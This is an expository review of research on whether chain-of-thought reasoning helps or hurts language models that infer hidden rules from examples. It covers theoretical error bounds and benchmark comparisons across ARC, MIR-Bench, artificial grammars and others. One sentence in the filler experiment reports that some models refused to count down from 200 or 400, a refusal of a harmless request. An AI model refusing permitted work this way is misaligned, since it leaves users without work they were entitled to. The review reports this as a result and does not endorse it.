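Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, study a task in which the limits of the examples do matter. The hidden rule is a list of D weights, w, and each output is the weighted sum of an input's D numbers. A small attention network sees L demonstrations and estimates the weights. Its chain of thought is a series of improved estimates, each of which it adds to the prompt before making the next. Starting from an estimate of zero, the error after t steps is:

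w − ŵₜ = (I − B)ᵗw

Here ŵₜ is the estimate, I is the identity matrix, and B combines the update that the network learned in training with the inputs in the prompt. B takes the place of γα, but it is a matrix, so a step can reduce the error in one direction and increase it in another. The steps add no new noise.

This is enough to produce a U-shape. For example, suppose a squared error of 3.9 in one direction is multiplied by 0.5625 at each step, while a squared error of 0.1 in another direction is multiplied by 1.5625. The total falls from 4 to 0.99 after four steps, then rises because the second error grows by more than the first shrinks.

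The outcome depends on the number of training tasks and the number of demonstrations. With too few training tasks, the learned update is faulty, and repeating it eventually amplifies the error. With enough of both, the error decays exponentially to zero. At the threshold between these two cases, the error decays more slowly, as a power of the number of steps. With noise-free training data and twice as many demonstrations as weights, the formula gives a threshold of 3.5 training tasks per weight. Just below the threshold, the best number of steps is inversely proportional to the distance from it, so better training makes longer reasoning useful.

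In the fourth regime, training is adequate but there are fewer demonstrations than weights, so the error settles above zero. With half as many demonstrations as weights and unlimited training tasks, about half of the initial error remains no matter how long the network reasons. This is a continuous form of underdetermination, because many lists of weights fit all the demonstrations.

Takanami and Pehlevan prove the exponential decay for unlimited training tasks and more demonstrations than weights. They derive the thresholds and the best length with less rigorous methods, and one step lacks a full proof, though simulations agree closely. The calculation assumes that D, L and the number of training tasks are very large and that the demonstrations at test time contain no noise. Small trained networks, including some with the softmax attention that language models use, showed the same broad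 patterns. However, a slightly wrong weight still gives a nearly correct output, which is often not the case for a slightly wrong rule about a list or a chess piece.

### How one wrong answer affects the next question

*On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) models a chain as a series of questions, each of which can depend on earlier answers. The answers do not have to be points in ordinary space. For 7 × 26, the questions are 7 × 2, then 10 × 14, then 7 × 6, and finally 140 + 42. The benefit is that a network can solve a problem unlike those in its training by turning it into familiar ones, but a wrong answer changes the later questions.

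They prove that the total expected loss is at most the loss on the last question when all earlier answers were correct, plus the loss from having drifted to a different last question. Without further assumptions, this second loss can be as large as the scoring allows, even if every answer the network gives is arbitrarily close to correct.

A limit exists if small changes have limited effects. Let φ be the most that a change in a question can be magnified in the network's answer, and δ the most that changes in earlier questions and answers can be magnified in the next question. When δ is at most 1 or φ is at least 1, the bound for a chain of K questions is proportional to

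1 + φδ + (φδ)² + … + (φδ)ᴷ⁻²

With ten questions and δ = 1, this sum is about 2 for φ = 0.5, 9 for φ = 1 and 75 for φ = 1.5. The drift can therefore stay bounded, grow linearly or grow exponentially, depending on φ. When φ is below 1 and δ is above 1, the drift can grow exponentially even if φδ is below 1. Zhang and colleagues construct cases that reach the bound exactly, so no tighter general bound is possible under these assumptions. The bound describes the worst case, however, and does not show that typical chains get worse with length.

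The theorem covers a fixed number of steps without randomness. It also takes the procedure for choosing questions as given and assumes that correct answers to those questions lead to the correct final answer. Multiplication has such a procedure, but a solver facing a hidden rule must work out which questions to ask. The framework allows discrete answers, but if two rules count only as the same or different, one wrong answer anywhere puts the network at the maximum distance from the truth. The bound then does not rule out the network failing every time.

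### More reasoning as more variance

In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), the explanation is that longer reasoning makes the final answer more variable. The answers follow a bell curve along a line, and the reward for an answer follows another bell curve centred on the best one. If G is the distance between the two centres and v is the sum of the two variances, the average reward is:

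(1/√(2πv)) × exp(−G²/(2v))

Increasing the variance of the answers at first brings more of them near the best one, but later scatters them too widely. The average reward peaks at v = G², where G is the distance from the typical answer to the centre of the reward curve, and v is the variance of the answers plus that of the reward curve. With G = 2 and a reward curve of variance 1, the average reward is 0.054 if the answers do not vary, 0.121 if their variance is 3, and 0.088 if it is 15. If the typical answer is within one standard deviation of the reward curve's centre, any increase in variance lowers the average reward.

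The formula is exact, but its link to reasoning length is empirical. Ghosal and colleagues measured this link on small 2025 reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, mainly one with 1.5 billion parameters. When they made it continue by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, its final answers to school mathematics problems became far more varied. Adding "Wait" may have caused some of this variation. The growing variation could also be a result of faulty reasoning rather than its cause. Ghosal and colleagues leave a formal theory to future work.

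The comparison with discrete rules is only partial. If a solver chooses between two rules and prefers the wrong one, making its choice more random raises its chance of picking the right one towards one half and never lowers it. That chance can rise and then fall only if there are at least three rules to choose from.

### Choosing among discrete answers

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, start from discrete choices. They argue that the error in picking one of m options grows in proportion to m^(2/d), where d is roughly the number of independent directions needed to describe the inputs. Splitting a choice among N answers into n equal steps leaves N^(1/n) options at each. Adding up the errors of the steps gives a total proportional to:

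n × N^(2/(dn))

For 1,000 possible answers, the formula gives these relative errors, which are comparable only within a row:

| Steps | 1 | 3 | 7 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 2 | 1,000 | 30 | 19 | 28 | 57 |
| d = 20 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 7.7 | 21 | 51 |

In the first row, error follows a U-shape with its minimum at (2/d) ln N, or about seven steps. Error falls at first because a few steps split one hard choice into several easy ones. Beyond ten steps, there are fewer than two real options per step on average, because many chains lead to the same answer. Each extra step then mostly adds another chance of error. In the second row, a direct answer is best. Under the same formula, the best choice can therefore be long reasoning, short reasoning or none.

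These results compare how upper bounds grow, so they do not prove which method makes fewer errors on a particular task. Small networks trained on artificial tasks behaved as predicted. Tests of two models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3, on mathematics problems were broadly consistent with there being a best reasoning length, though Nadgir and colleagues say the tests are not conclusive.

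The theory resembles a choice among rules more closely than a moving belief does, but it assumes that the network has already identified the plausible next steps and errs only in choosing between them. Nadgir and colleagues consider this realistic for deduction, mathematics and programming. In induction, however, the right hypothesis may be missing from the options. For example, a solver that never generates the rule "largest odd item" cannot select it, however many steps it takes.

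## Direct answers against written reasoning on input-output examples

The models compared on the card and chess games differed in size, age and training. A cleaner test gives one model the same demonstrations twice, asking once for only an answer and once for reasoning followed by an answer. *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on 16 models with 8,594 puzzles. Direct answering scored about five percentage points higher on average. *MIR-Bench* (Yan, Ling and colleagues, 2025) also found that most models did worse when forced to write out their reasoning, although reasoning models ranked highest. Nearly all the models in both studies date from early 2025 or before.

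### Nine datasets, with and without reasoning

The 16 models include GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and range from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, to Mistral Small 3, from 2025. Zheng and colleagues left reasoning models out of the main comparison because these do not support direct answering.

Each puzzle has 2 to 14 demonstrations that follow one rule, and the model must give the output for a new input. With one prompt, the model must give the answer in a fixed data format "without any explanation". With the other, it must reason first, and the reasoning and the answer go in separate fields of the same format. The demonstrations contain no worked reasoning with either prompt.

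| Dataset | What the model must do | Demonstrations | Direct | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Transform a coloured grid | 2–10 | 10.0% | 7.5% |
| MiniARC | Transform a small grid | 2–8 | 17.1% | 10.4% |
| 1D-ARC | Transform a single row | 3 | 41.3% | 34.9% |
| RAVEN | Complete a pattern of symbols | 2 | 17.3% | 7.4% |
| SCAN | Turn English commands into actions | 5–8 | 62.8% | 60.0% |
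| MiniSCAN | Translate invented words | 14 | 20.9% | 17.2% |
| COGS | Translate English into a formal notation | 10 | 19.7% | 14.9% |
| SALT | Translate English by invented rules | 4 | 37.7% | 34.2% |
| List Functions | Transform a list of numbers | 3 | 44.6% | 38.8% |

Across the nine datasets, the models averaged about 30 per cent correct when answering directly and 25 per cent with written reasoning, a relative advantage of 20 per cent for direct answers. The relative advantage was 42 per cent on the four symbolic datasets (the three kinds of ARC puzzle and RAVEN) and 10 per cent on the four language datasets. In the paper's full tables, direct answering scored higher in 126 of the 142 model-dataset pairs. Several of the exceptions are weak models with very low scores, such as Mistral-7B, which got 0 per cent directly and 1 per cent with reasoning on 1D-ARC.

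Zheng and colleagues' claim that reasoning hurt smaller models more is true in proportion to the models' scores, but not in points. Averaged over the datasets, Llama 3.1 8B lost 4.9 points, GPT-4o 5.3 and DeepSeek-V3 6.8. Larger size did not prevent the loss, at least among the models of that period.

On COGS and List Functions, where the number of demonstrations can vary, direct answering gained more than written reasoning as the number rose from 3 to 15, which widened its lead. This is hard to reconcile with the view that reasoning fails only because the examples leave the rule open, since more demonstrations should rule out more wrong hypotheses and so help a solver that checks hypotheses in writing.

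Two more elaborate kinds of reasoning did even worse. ReAct, in which a model alternates thoughts, actions and observations, scored 8.0 points below direct answering. Tree of Thoughts, which explores several lines of reasoning, scored 9.6 points below. Neither method was tested fully, because Zheng and colleagues reduced each to a single prompt. For ReAct, they gave the model no tools, so it had to make up its own observations. For Tree of Thoughts, they told it to imagine three experts who leave the discussion when they notice a mistake.

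Some of these scores seem to reflect formatting failures. Mistral Small 3 solved 47.5 per cent of the 901 1D-ARC puzzles directly but none with the ReAct prompt. Even poor reasoning should get a few answers right by luck, so it is more likely that the grading program could not read the replies. Zheng and colleagues do not report how many replies were unreadable. Formatting could also explain part of the loss with ordinary chains of thought, since those prompts too required the model to fit long reasoning into a data format.

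### Sonnets and countdowns in place of reasoning

When a model answers directly, its output follows the demonstrations almost immediately and continues their pattern. A chain of thought typically puts 150 to 500 tokens between the demonstrations and the answer. Zheng and colleagues suspected that this distance alone hurts performance, and they tested this on six of the models by replacing the reasoning with filler.

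In one version, the model recited one, two, four or eight Shakespeare sonnets before answering. In the other, it counted down to one from 50, 100, 200 or 400. The filler was unrelated to the puzzle and ranged from about 150 to 1,200 tokens. Accuracy generally fell as the filler got longer. The exception was the countdown on COGS, where some models refused to count from 200 or 400.

Distance therefore matters, but it can't be the only factor. On MiniARC and COGS, models did better after reciting filler than after reasoning about the puzzle, even when the filler was longer, so the content of the reasoning must have made their answers worse on those datasets.

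In the reverse experiment, Zheng and colleagues kept the reasoning but moved it so that it no longer separated the demonstrations from the answer. They collected each model's chain of thought, had GPT-4o-mini delete any final answer from it, and placed the rest before the demonstrations. The model that had written the reasoning then answered directly. It did much better than with the reasoning in its usual place, but still worse than with no reasoning at all.

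The improvement fits the distance explanation, but moving the text also meant that the model no longer had to write its reasoning and its answer in one reply, which would have removed any formatting trouble. A bad argument could also have less influence on the answer when it is at the top of the prompt than when the model has just written it. A version that kept the reasoning after the demonstrations, but in a separate reply before the answer, would help to tell these explanations apart.

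### Right answers from wrong rules

Zheng and colleagues next scored rule inference separately from rule application, using List Functions and MiniSCAN, whose true rules they had. To test inference, they gave a model the demonstrations and prompted it for the rule. On List Functions, the model wrote the rule as a Python function, which they ran on all the available inputs. On MiniSCAN, it described the rules in words, and Qwen2.5-72B graded the descriptions, agreeing with human graders about 97 per cent of the time. To test application, they gave the model the true rule and prompted it for the output for the new input.

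All six models applied rules better than they inferred them, the opposite of the weakness that Qiu and colleagues noticed in the 2023 version of GPT-4. This gap is partly to be expected from any solver, because three demonstrations may fit more than one rule, whereas the true rule determines the output.

In one of the paper's examples, the lists [81,18,0,41,0,89], [43,47,41,83,0,22] and [20,89,0,53,73] become [41,0,89], [22] and [53,73]. The intended rule is to keep everything after the first 0. "Keep everything after the first single-digit number" also fits all three demonstrations and gives the right output for the test input, [18,91,89,21,0,53,40,93]. It would fail on a list such as [12,5,0,7], so a grader who tested it on enough lists would mark it wrong. Some of the failures to infer the rule may therefore be reasonable guesses from too little evidence.

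On this puzzle, Llama 3.1 405B reasoned that the rule selects numbers by comparing each one with its neighbour, and it wrote a function to match. The function returns [89,21,53,40] on the test input, but the model then answered [53,40,93], which is correct even though it doesn't follow from its rule.

MiniSCAN suggests that such cases are common. With chain-of-thought reasoning, the six models answered 16.65 per cent of the questions correctly, but they succeeded at both inference and application on only 5.32 per cent. The first figure could hardly be three times the second if a correct answer required inferring the right rule and applying it correctly. On List Functions the two figures were close, so the two-step account may be adequate there.

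Some right answers have a simple explanation even when the model's rule is wrong. In the paper's MiniSCAN example, Qwen2.5-72B treated "thrioks" as an ordinary word, when it is an instruction to swap what comes before it with what comes after. The test sentence has only one translatable word, "throds", so the correct answer is one word repeated, and swapping its parts changes nothing. The model needed only the right number of repetitions. Its written rules would have put a wrong word in the middle, but the model left that word out.

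Zheng and colleagues explain these results with an explicit-implicit duality. In the explicit process, the model writes down a rule and applies it. The implicit process, which resembles transduction, is whatever lets the model answer directly, and it continues while the model writes. They think written reasoning does worse because the explicit process often finds a wrong rule, which misleads the model, and because the added text separates the examples from the answer, which weakens the implicit process that might otherwise have answered correctly.

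To estimate how much explicit and implicit reasoning each contribute, Zheng and colleagues took the questions that models got right with written reasoning. They checked whether the model had inferred the right rule and whether it also got the question right when answering directly. On List Functions, cases with a wrong rule and a right direct answer were 7.5 times as common as cases with a right rule and a wrong direct answer. On MiniSCAN, they were 3.6 times as common. Zheng and colleagues conclude that implicit reasoning makes up for failures of explicit reasoning far more often than the reverse.

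These ratios are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose direct answers are right on 20 per cent of questions and stated rules on 5 per cent, close to the MiniSCAN rates, and the two are independent. A wrong rule would then coincide with a right direct answer on 19 per cent of questions (0.20 × 0.95), and a right rule with a wrong direct answer on 4 per cent (0.05 × 0.80). The ratio would be almost five without any rescue. The comparison is rough because the published ratios cover only questions answered correctly with reasoning, but a large ratio mainly reflects direct answers being right more often than stated rules. The Llama example is better evidence because the model's answer visibly contradicts its own function.

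### Reasoning models on the same puzzles

The chains of thought in the main experiment were short, and none of the 16 models had the training that produces long ones. Zheng and colleagues therefore tested three reasoning models on one dataset of each type. The next table compares them with four ordinary models that answered directly. It counts each token a model wrote as one and each prompt token as a quarter.

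| Model | MiniARC | COGS | RAVEN | Average | Cost in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, direct | 23.5% | 20.4% | 23.7% | 22.5% | 199 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, direct | 24.8% | 36.0% | 24.3% | 28.4% | 199 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, direct | 26.7% | 24.4% | 25.3% | 25.5% | 202 |
| DeepSeek-V3, direct | 27.5% | 30.8% | 21.1% | 26.5% | 190 |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 18.7% | 13.0% | 8.8% | 13.5% | 1,737 |
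| o1-mini, reasoning | 30.2% | 10.6% | 15.3% | 18.7% | 3,072 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 28.9% | 24.0% | 27.6% | 26.8% | 2,432 |

On average, the reasoning models cost 12 times as much as the ordinary models and wrote about 40 times as many tokens. Two of them, QwQ-32B and o1-mini, did clearly worse than the ordinary models, but both are small, and most of the models that did better are much larger.

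DeepSeek's two models allow a fairer comparison, since each has 671 billion parameters. R1, which was trained to reason, averaged 26.8 per cent across three datasets. On the same datasets, V3 averaged 26.5 per cent when it answered directly and 12.8 per cent when prompted to reason in writing. R1 therefore scored about twice as high as V3 did with written reasoning, but almost the same as V3 did with direct answers. Compared with those direct answers, R1 did better on RAVEN and worse on COGS.

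COGS may be a poor test of reasoning. Its ten demonstrations are a sample from a dataset that researchers built to see whether trained networks can handle new combinations of words and structures. If none of the ten shows how to write a particular structure, reasoning cannot recover the notation, and the model has to guess from similar notations in its training data.

### Functions from programming exercises

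*MIR-Bench* uses functions defined by known programs and gives models far more examples. Yan and colleagues collected 3,182 introductory exercises with solutions from three sets of programming problems. For each exercise, GPT-4o wrote a program to generate random inputs, and the solution computed the outputs. Each function had 20,000 examples and ten test inputs meant to be slightly harder, such as longer lists or larger numbers. A model saw between 4 and 2,048 examples and had to predict the exact output for a test input.

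Several filters cut the collection to 693 functions. Yan and colleagues then picked 300 of them for which they expected extra examples to help most, and called this set MIR-Core. A typical function might remove duplicates from a list or count the steps needed to reduce a number to zero.

For most models, accuracy stopped rising by 256 examples, well before the prompt became too long. Yan and colleagues also tested five models on prompts filled out by repeating the same 16 examples. The models were more accurate with distinct examples than with repeated ones, so they did use the additional information. This advantage shrank beyond 512 examples, which Yan and colleagues attribute to distraction.

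The models could choose whether to reason in writing, and all 21 in the later version of the paper were more accurate when they did not. GPT-4o got 54 per cent right without written reasoning and 49 per cent with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro got 56 and 34 per cent. These figures may exaggerate the harm of written reasoning, because models may choose it more often when a problem is hard.

Yan and colleagues therefore tested one prompt that required written reasoning and another that forbade it. The gap shrank, which suggests that the models had indeed been using written reasoning more on harder problems, but among the ordinary models it closed only for GPT-4o-mini. As in the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, direct answers improved more with extra examples than written reasoning did. For DeepSeek-R1 and the two early o1 models, requiring written reasoning worked about as well as forbidding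 it, or slightly better.

A filler experiment gave a different result from the one with sonnets. Six ordinary models wrote 700 characters of nonsense, the average length of their forced reasoning, and then answered. They generally did much worse than when they reasoned instead, and stronger models benefited more from real reasoning. The content of the reasoning therefore helped in this experiment, though it had hurt on MiniARC and COGS. The most likely reason is that the tasks involve different kinds of rules. A model that has read a lot of code can often name a function such as "remove the duplicates", whereas rules for grids are harder to put into words.

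If the content of the reasoning is useful, some other effect must outweigh that benefit. Yan and colleagues suggest that reasoning breaks the "structural coherence" of the examples. They illustrate this with a function that returns the larger of two numbers. When a prompt repeats the pattern of two inputs and an output hundreds of times, the network can pick up the relation through attention, a process that some theoretical work compares to fitting a regression. A chain of thought interrupts the repetition, and the model has to get from the inputs to a text and then from the text to the output. This idea is close to the distance explanation, and it correctly predicts that the gap widens with more examples. Neither group has tested it by examining attention in these prompts.

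Showing models examples of good reasoning helped little. Yan and colleagues gave two Gemini models up to 32 chains of thought in which GPT-4o had solved other problems. With four examples of the function, this raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 38.7 to 43.0 per cent. With 64 examples it made no difference, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's score dropped from 47.8 to 45.2 per cent. Having models write a program and then running it also gave mixed results.

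### How reasoning models could still lead

Even so, o1-mini and o1-preview, both from September 2024, clearly outperformed the other 13 models in the original comparison, and the reasoning models that Yan and colleagues added later also did well. The next table shows MIR-Core results when models could choose. The last column is a weighted average of the two columns before it and counts unreadable replies as wrong.

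| Model | Replies with visible reasoning | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10% | 30% | 76% | 68% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 33% | 70% | 66% |
| o1-preview | 57% | 59% | 80% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 59% | 78% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 49% | 54% | 53% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21% | 34% | 56% | 51% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 76% | 31% | 40% | 32% |

(An earlier version of the paper attaches o1-mini's figures to o1-preview and the reverse. Their overall scores are nearly equal either way.)

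Yan and colleagues counted only visible reasoning, classing a reply as reasoned if it had at least 20 characters before the final answer. OpenAI's o1 models reason in hidden text before writing the reply, so a bare answer from o1-mini counts as direct even if thousands of hidden tokens came before it. DeepSeek-R1 also finishes its long chain of thought before it starts its reply. For these models, the prompt against reasoning ruled out only an explanation written afterward. That would explain why forcing them to explain made so little difference.

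Ordinary models did worse when a prompt made them write a short chain of thought, whereas models with extensive training in reasoning did better than ordinary models and probably reasoned at length every time. A long chain leaves room to check several rules, which a chain of 700 characters barely allows. But o1-mini and GPT-4o differ in more than reasoning, so their scores alone can't show how much of o1-mini's lead comes from reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most accurate ordinary model in the table, also reasoned visibly in 99 per cent of its replies, although it did better when the prompt forbade visible reasoning.

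The way Yan and colleagues chose the problems may have hidden some of the benefit of reasoning. They removed every function for which five ordinary models scored zero on all ten test inputs at every number of examples. One removed function skips the first item of a list and keeps each later item that is divisible by its position, counting from zero. This rule is hard to see at a glance but easy to check once someone thinks of it, so testing hypotheses in writing should help. The filter used no reasoning models, and four of the five models it did use also answered directly most of the time on MIR-Core. It therefore favoured functions that ordinary models can handle without reasoning, and a fuller set might have given o1 a larger lead and forced reasoning a smaller deficit.

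Zheng and colleagues' table still differs, with o1-mini well behind ordinary models and DeepSeek-R1 level with the best of them. The two studies share no datasets, and models that are good at code have an advantage on *MIR-Bench*. Dozens of examples also leave less doubt about the rule than the two to eight in a MiniARC puzzle, so a model that tests its hypotheses is more likely to settle on the intended rule.

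### When some of the examples are wrong

A single wrong example can mislead a solver that requires a rule to fit every example. Yan and colleagues tested this on 15 models by corrupting between 1/64 and 3/4 of the examples. Each wrong example kept its input but took its output from a different example of the same function. In the prompts, they either didn't mention errors, warned that there were some, or gave the exact number.

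Accuracy dropped only slightly as long as fewer than one in eight examples were wrong, and it remained decent even when three in four were. Warnings made little difference for most models. With 64 examples, 56 are still correct when one in eight is wrong, and 16 are when three in four are wrong. The errors were also random, so no competing rule explained them. A deliberate or systematic error, such as a rule that changes for even numbers, would be much harder to ignore.

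In *Patterns Over Principles*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) conclude instead that inductive reasoning in language models is fragile when observations are noisy. The results may differ partly because the studies measure different things. Zheng and colleagues list that work among studies of rule inference, while *MIR-Bench* scores only predicted outputs. A model that answers from similar examples can tolerate a few bad ones, but a model that must state a single rule has to decide which examples to reject. The number of examples also matters. If one of three is wrong, the other two may fit dozens of rules, and the solver can't rely on a majority to identify the right one.

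The robustness in *MIR-Bench* may therefore hold mostly for direct answers. Yan and colleagues could have tested this by comparing forced reasoning with direct answers on corrupted examples, but they didn't. The abstract of their NeurIPS 2025 version replaces the first version's "inductive reasoning" with "pattern recognition", which is a better name for the task because models don't have to state a rule.

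### What is known about newer models

It is unclear whether the gap persists in models from late 2025 and 2026, because there appear to be no published reruns of either study on them. The later reasoning models in *MIR-Bench*, such as o3-mini and the December 2024 version of o1, are almost two years old, and Yan and colleagues left most of them out of the forced-reasoning test.

The closest recent study, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026), tested two small models from 2024 that were also among Zheng and colleagues' 16. It used 25 tasks rather than repeating the induction puzzles. Chain-of-thought reasoning raised average accuracy from 46 to 69 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 52 to 77 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B, though it lowered accuracy on some tasks. On Zheng and colleagues' nine datasets, reasoning had lowered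 accuracy from 15.5 to 10.6 per cent for Llama and from 17.8 to 11.7 per cent for Qwen. These models can clearly benefit from writing out their reasoning, so their losses on hidden rules are at least partly due to the puzzles or the prompts.

Mehrafarin and Konstas also found that direct answers can be more accurate than they usually are. They took internal states of the network from chains of thought and sorted them by whether inserting each one into a direct prompt led to the right answer. From these they calculated a direction for each question and turned the direct prompt's last internal state towards it once, before the model began to write. This raised accuracy to 85 per cent for Llama and 86 per cent for Qwen, higher than with full chains of thought, and used a tenth of the tokens. Sorting the states requires the right answer, so the method can't solve a new puzzle. But the result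 shows that these networks can often reach the right answer with very little writing, as the explicit-implicit account assumes.

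## The same model with reasoning switched on and off

In the experiments by Zheng and colleagues and by Yan and colleagues, models did better when they answered directly than when they wrote out their reasoning, but most were ordinary models that wrote short chains of thought when prompted. Many newer models have a switch that makes them write a long chain of thought, which developers call thinking, before they answer. With the switch off, they answer directly. Both modes use the same weights, whereas the comparison on the card and chess games was between different models. A tester can also compare the modes question by question, counting the questions that the model gets right in only one of them.

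### What else the switch changes

Turning thinking off does not always stop a model from reasoning. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 11,394 tokens with thinking on and 4,062 with it off on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) reports 113 "reflective" tokens in the same model's thinking-off replies to another set of mathematics problems, and none in the replies of an older Qwen model that has no thinking mode. This leftover reasoning makes the two conditions more alike, so a test can understate how much reasoning helps or hurts. A tight limit on the length of direct answers mostly prevents this.

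Training is harder to control for, because a model with little practice at answering directly may do worse with thinking off than a model built for direct answers. Testers can compare separately trained thinking and direct-answer models, but then the weights differ. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with 15 open-weight models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. The thinking models were more accurate on four of six benchmarks and less accurate on a test of logical arguments (54.1 per cent against 58.4). The models saw no demonstrations on any of the six, so the results provide little evidence about learning a rule from examples.

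Token limits and answer extraction can also produce a difference that has nothing to do with reasoning. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on exact string operations, such as counting letters. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-32B, always reasons, and turning thinking "off" changed only how the software accounted for the reasoning. Yet the model found the longest string in a list 99.8 per cent of the time with thinking "on" and 43 per cent of the time with it "off". The gap may have arisen because the token limit was 8,192 with thinking "on" but only 2,048 with it "off", which could have cut some replies short, or because the extraction program misread some replies.

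The same study may also have the opposite problem. Google's Gemma 4 31B did six tasks, each once with English and once with random strings, and eight of its twelve scores were the same to a tenth of a point with thinking on and off. Larni and colleagues suggest that thinking adds nothing useful on such easy tasks, but the scores would also match if switching thinking on produced hardly any of it.

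### Artificial grammars

The best-known test of this kind predates thinking modes, so it compared two prompts. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models, like people, do worse on certain tasks when they deliberate. One of these tasks was artificial-grammar learning, which psychologists have studied since the 1960s.

A finite-state grammar produces strings by moving between states and writing a letter at each move. A small one might write M, then any number of Vs (or none), then X. After the X, it either writes S and stops or goes back to the beginning. Its strings include MXS, MVXS, MVVXS and MXMVXS.

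People in these experiments study valid strings and then judge new ones, often accurately but without being able to explain how. In some studies, though not all, people did worse after being told to look for rules. The small grammar shows how that could happen. The string MVSXS, which is MVVXS with one letter changed, is invalid. Someone with a feel for which letters go together may notice that V never comes just before S in the examples. Someone who tries to put the rule into words might settle on "starts with M and ends with XS", which fits all four examples but also accepts MVSXS.

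Psychologists disagree about whether people learn rules in this task. *Unifying Computing and Cognition* describes an alternative, that people learn which pairs of letters occur often. For the small grammar, knowing the pairs is enough, because valid strings contain only six different pairs and the four examples include all of them. According to *Which Neural Network Architecture matches Human Behavior in Artificial Grammar Learning?* (2019), earlier experiments suggest that people rely more on implicit learning as grammars become more complex.

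Liu and colleagues generated 100 grammars and wrote 44 test strings for each, which gave 4,400 questions. Half the test strings were valid and half had one wrong letter. For each question, a model received 15 valid strings and had to classify a new one as valid or invalid, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Model | Direct | With reasoning | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% | −23.1 |
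| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% | −8.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% | −8.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 61.95% | −6.05 |
| Llama 3 70B | 60.5% | 58.3% | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.52% | 51.54% | −1.98 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.7% | 57.9% | −1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% | +1.8 |

Seven of the eight models did worse with reasoning, but only GPT-4o scored high enough without it to have room for a large drop. Several of the others were already close to guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained as much as Llama 3 8B lost. Liu and colleagues count Llama's loss as statistically significant but treat Claude's gain as no real change, apparently because they tested only for drops.

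The abstract reports a larger drop, 36.3 points, but this compares two different models. On a subset of 440 questions, GPT-4o scored 94.0 per cent with direct answers and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 57.7. The subset was unusually easy for GPT-4o, which had scored 87.5 per cent on the full set. Chance would rarely produce such a difference if the questions had been drawn one by one, but it could if the subset consisted of ten whole grammars (10 × 44 = 440). On what seems to be the same subset, GPT-4o scored 62.5 per cent with reasoning and 64.5 with a version of Tree of Thoughts. Its score therefore fell by about 30 points without a change of model, which is most of the 36.3-point gap.

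These questions put a solver that tests hypotheses at a disadvantage. All 15 examples are valid strings, so none can refute a rule that is too broad, such as "every string is valid". As in the number game, the solver has to favour a narrower rule that also fits. An impression of which letters go together may be a better guide to that rule than a short verbal statement.

Despite its losses elsewhere, GPT-4o did better with reasoning on a deductive task, spotting contradictions between pairs of statements. Its accuracy rose from 53.2 to 93.9 per cent on one set of sentences, although Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost a few points on the same set.

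### A rule with exceptions

Only one of the study's five other tasks is inductive. (The others are recognising faces, spotting contradictions, estimating the water level in tilted cups and choosing the best of several apartments.) A model sorts ten vehicles into two categories, one at a time, and gets feedback after each. It then repeats the list, up to 15 times, until it gets all ten right in one pass. One feature predicts the category for 80 per cent of vehicles, three are irrelevant, and each vehicle has a unique colour.

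| Model | Passes needed, direct | Passes needed, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.4 | 5.5 |

With reasoning, GPT-4o reached about eight correct out of ten after four or five passes and then stopped improving. The 80 per cent feature alone gives eight out of ten. Liu and colleagues think that reasoning made the model rely on the general rule and neglect the correct answers already in its prompt.

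This failure has little to do with inferring a rule. The same ten vehicles come back in every pass, so the best strategy is to look up each colour in the record and copy its category. That strategy would fail on an eleventh vehicle in a new colour, whereas the general rule would still be right about 80 per cent of the time. A good reasoner would have kept the rule and listed the two exceptions, but GPT-4o seems not to have done so, even though it was shown the exceptions on every pass.

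### Larger reasoning budgets on everyday pictures

All those models are from 2024. In *MMR-Life*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 37 newer models, up to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 2,646 multiple-choice questions about sets of mostly real-life photographs. In the 429 inductive questions, the model has to generalise a pattern from the pictures and choose among five options.

Li and colleagues tested models that have no thinking mode, both with and without a chain of thought. They also tested thinking models with adjustable budgets at minimal, medium and high settings. On inductive questions, the models without a thinking mode did worse with a chain of thought, and the thinking models did no better with a larger budget. The charts show these effects, but the text gives only their direction. With 429 questions, a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so small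 differences could be due to chance.

Across 14 models, overall accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of reply length. But this trend compares different models, and the better ones may simply write more. The budget test varied reply length within one model, and longer replies did not improve its accuracy on inductive questions.

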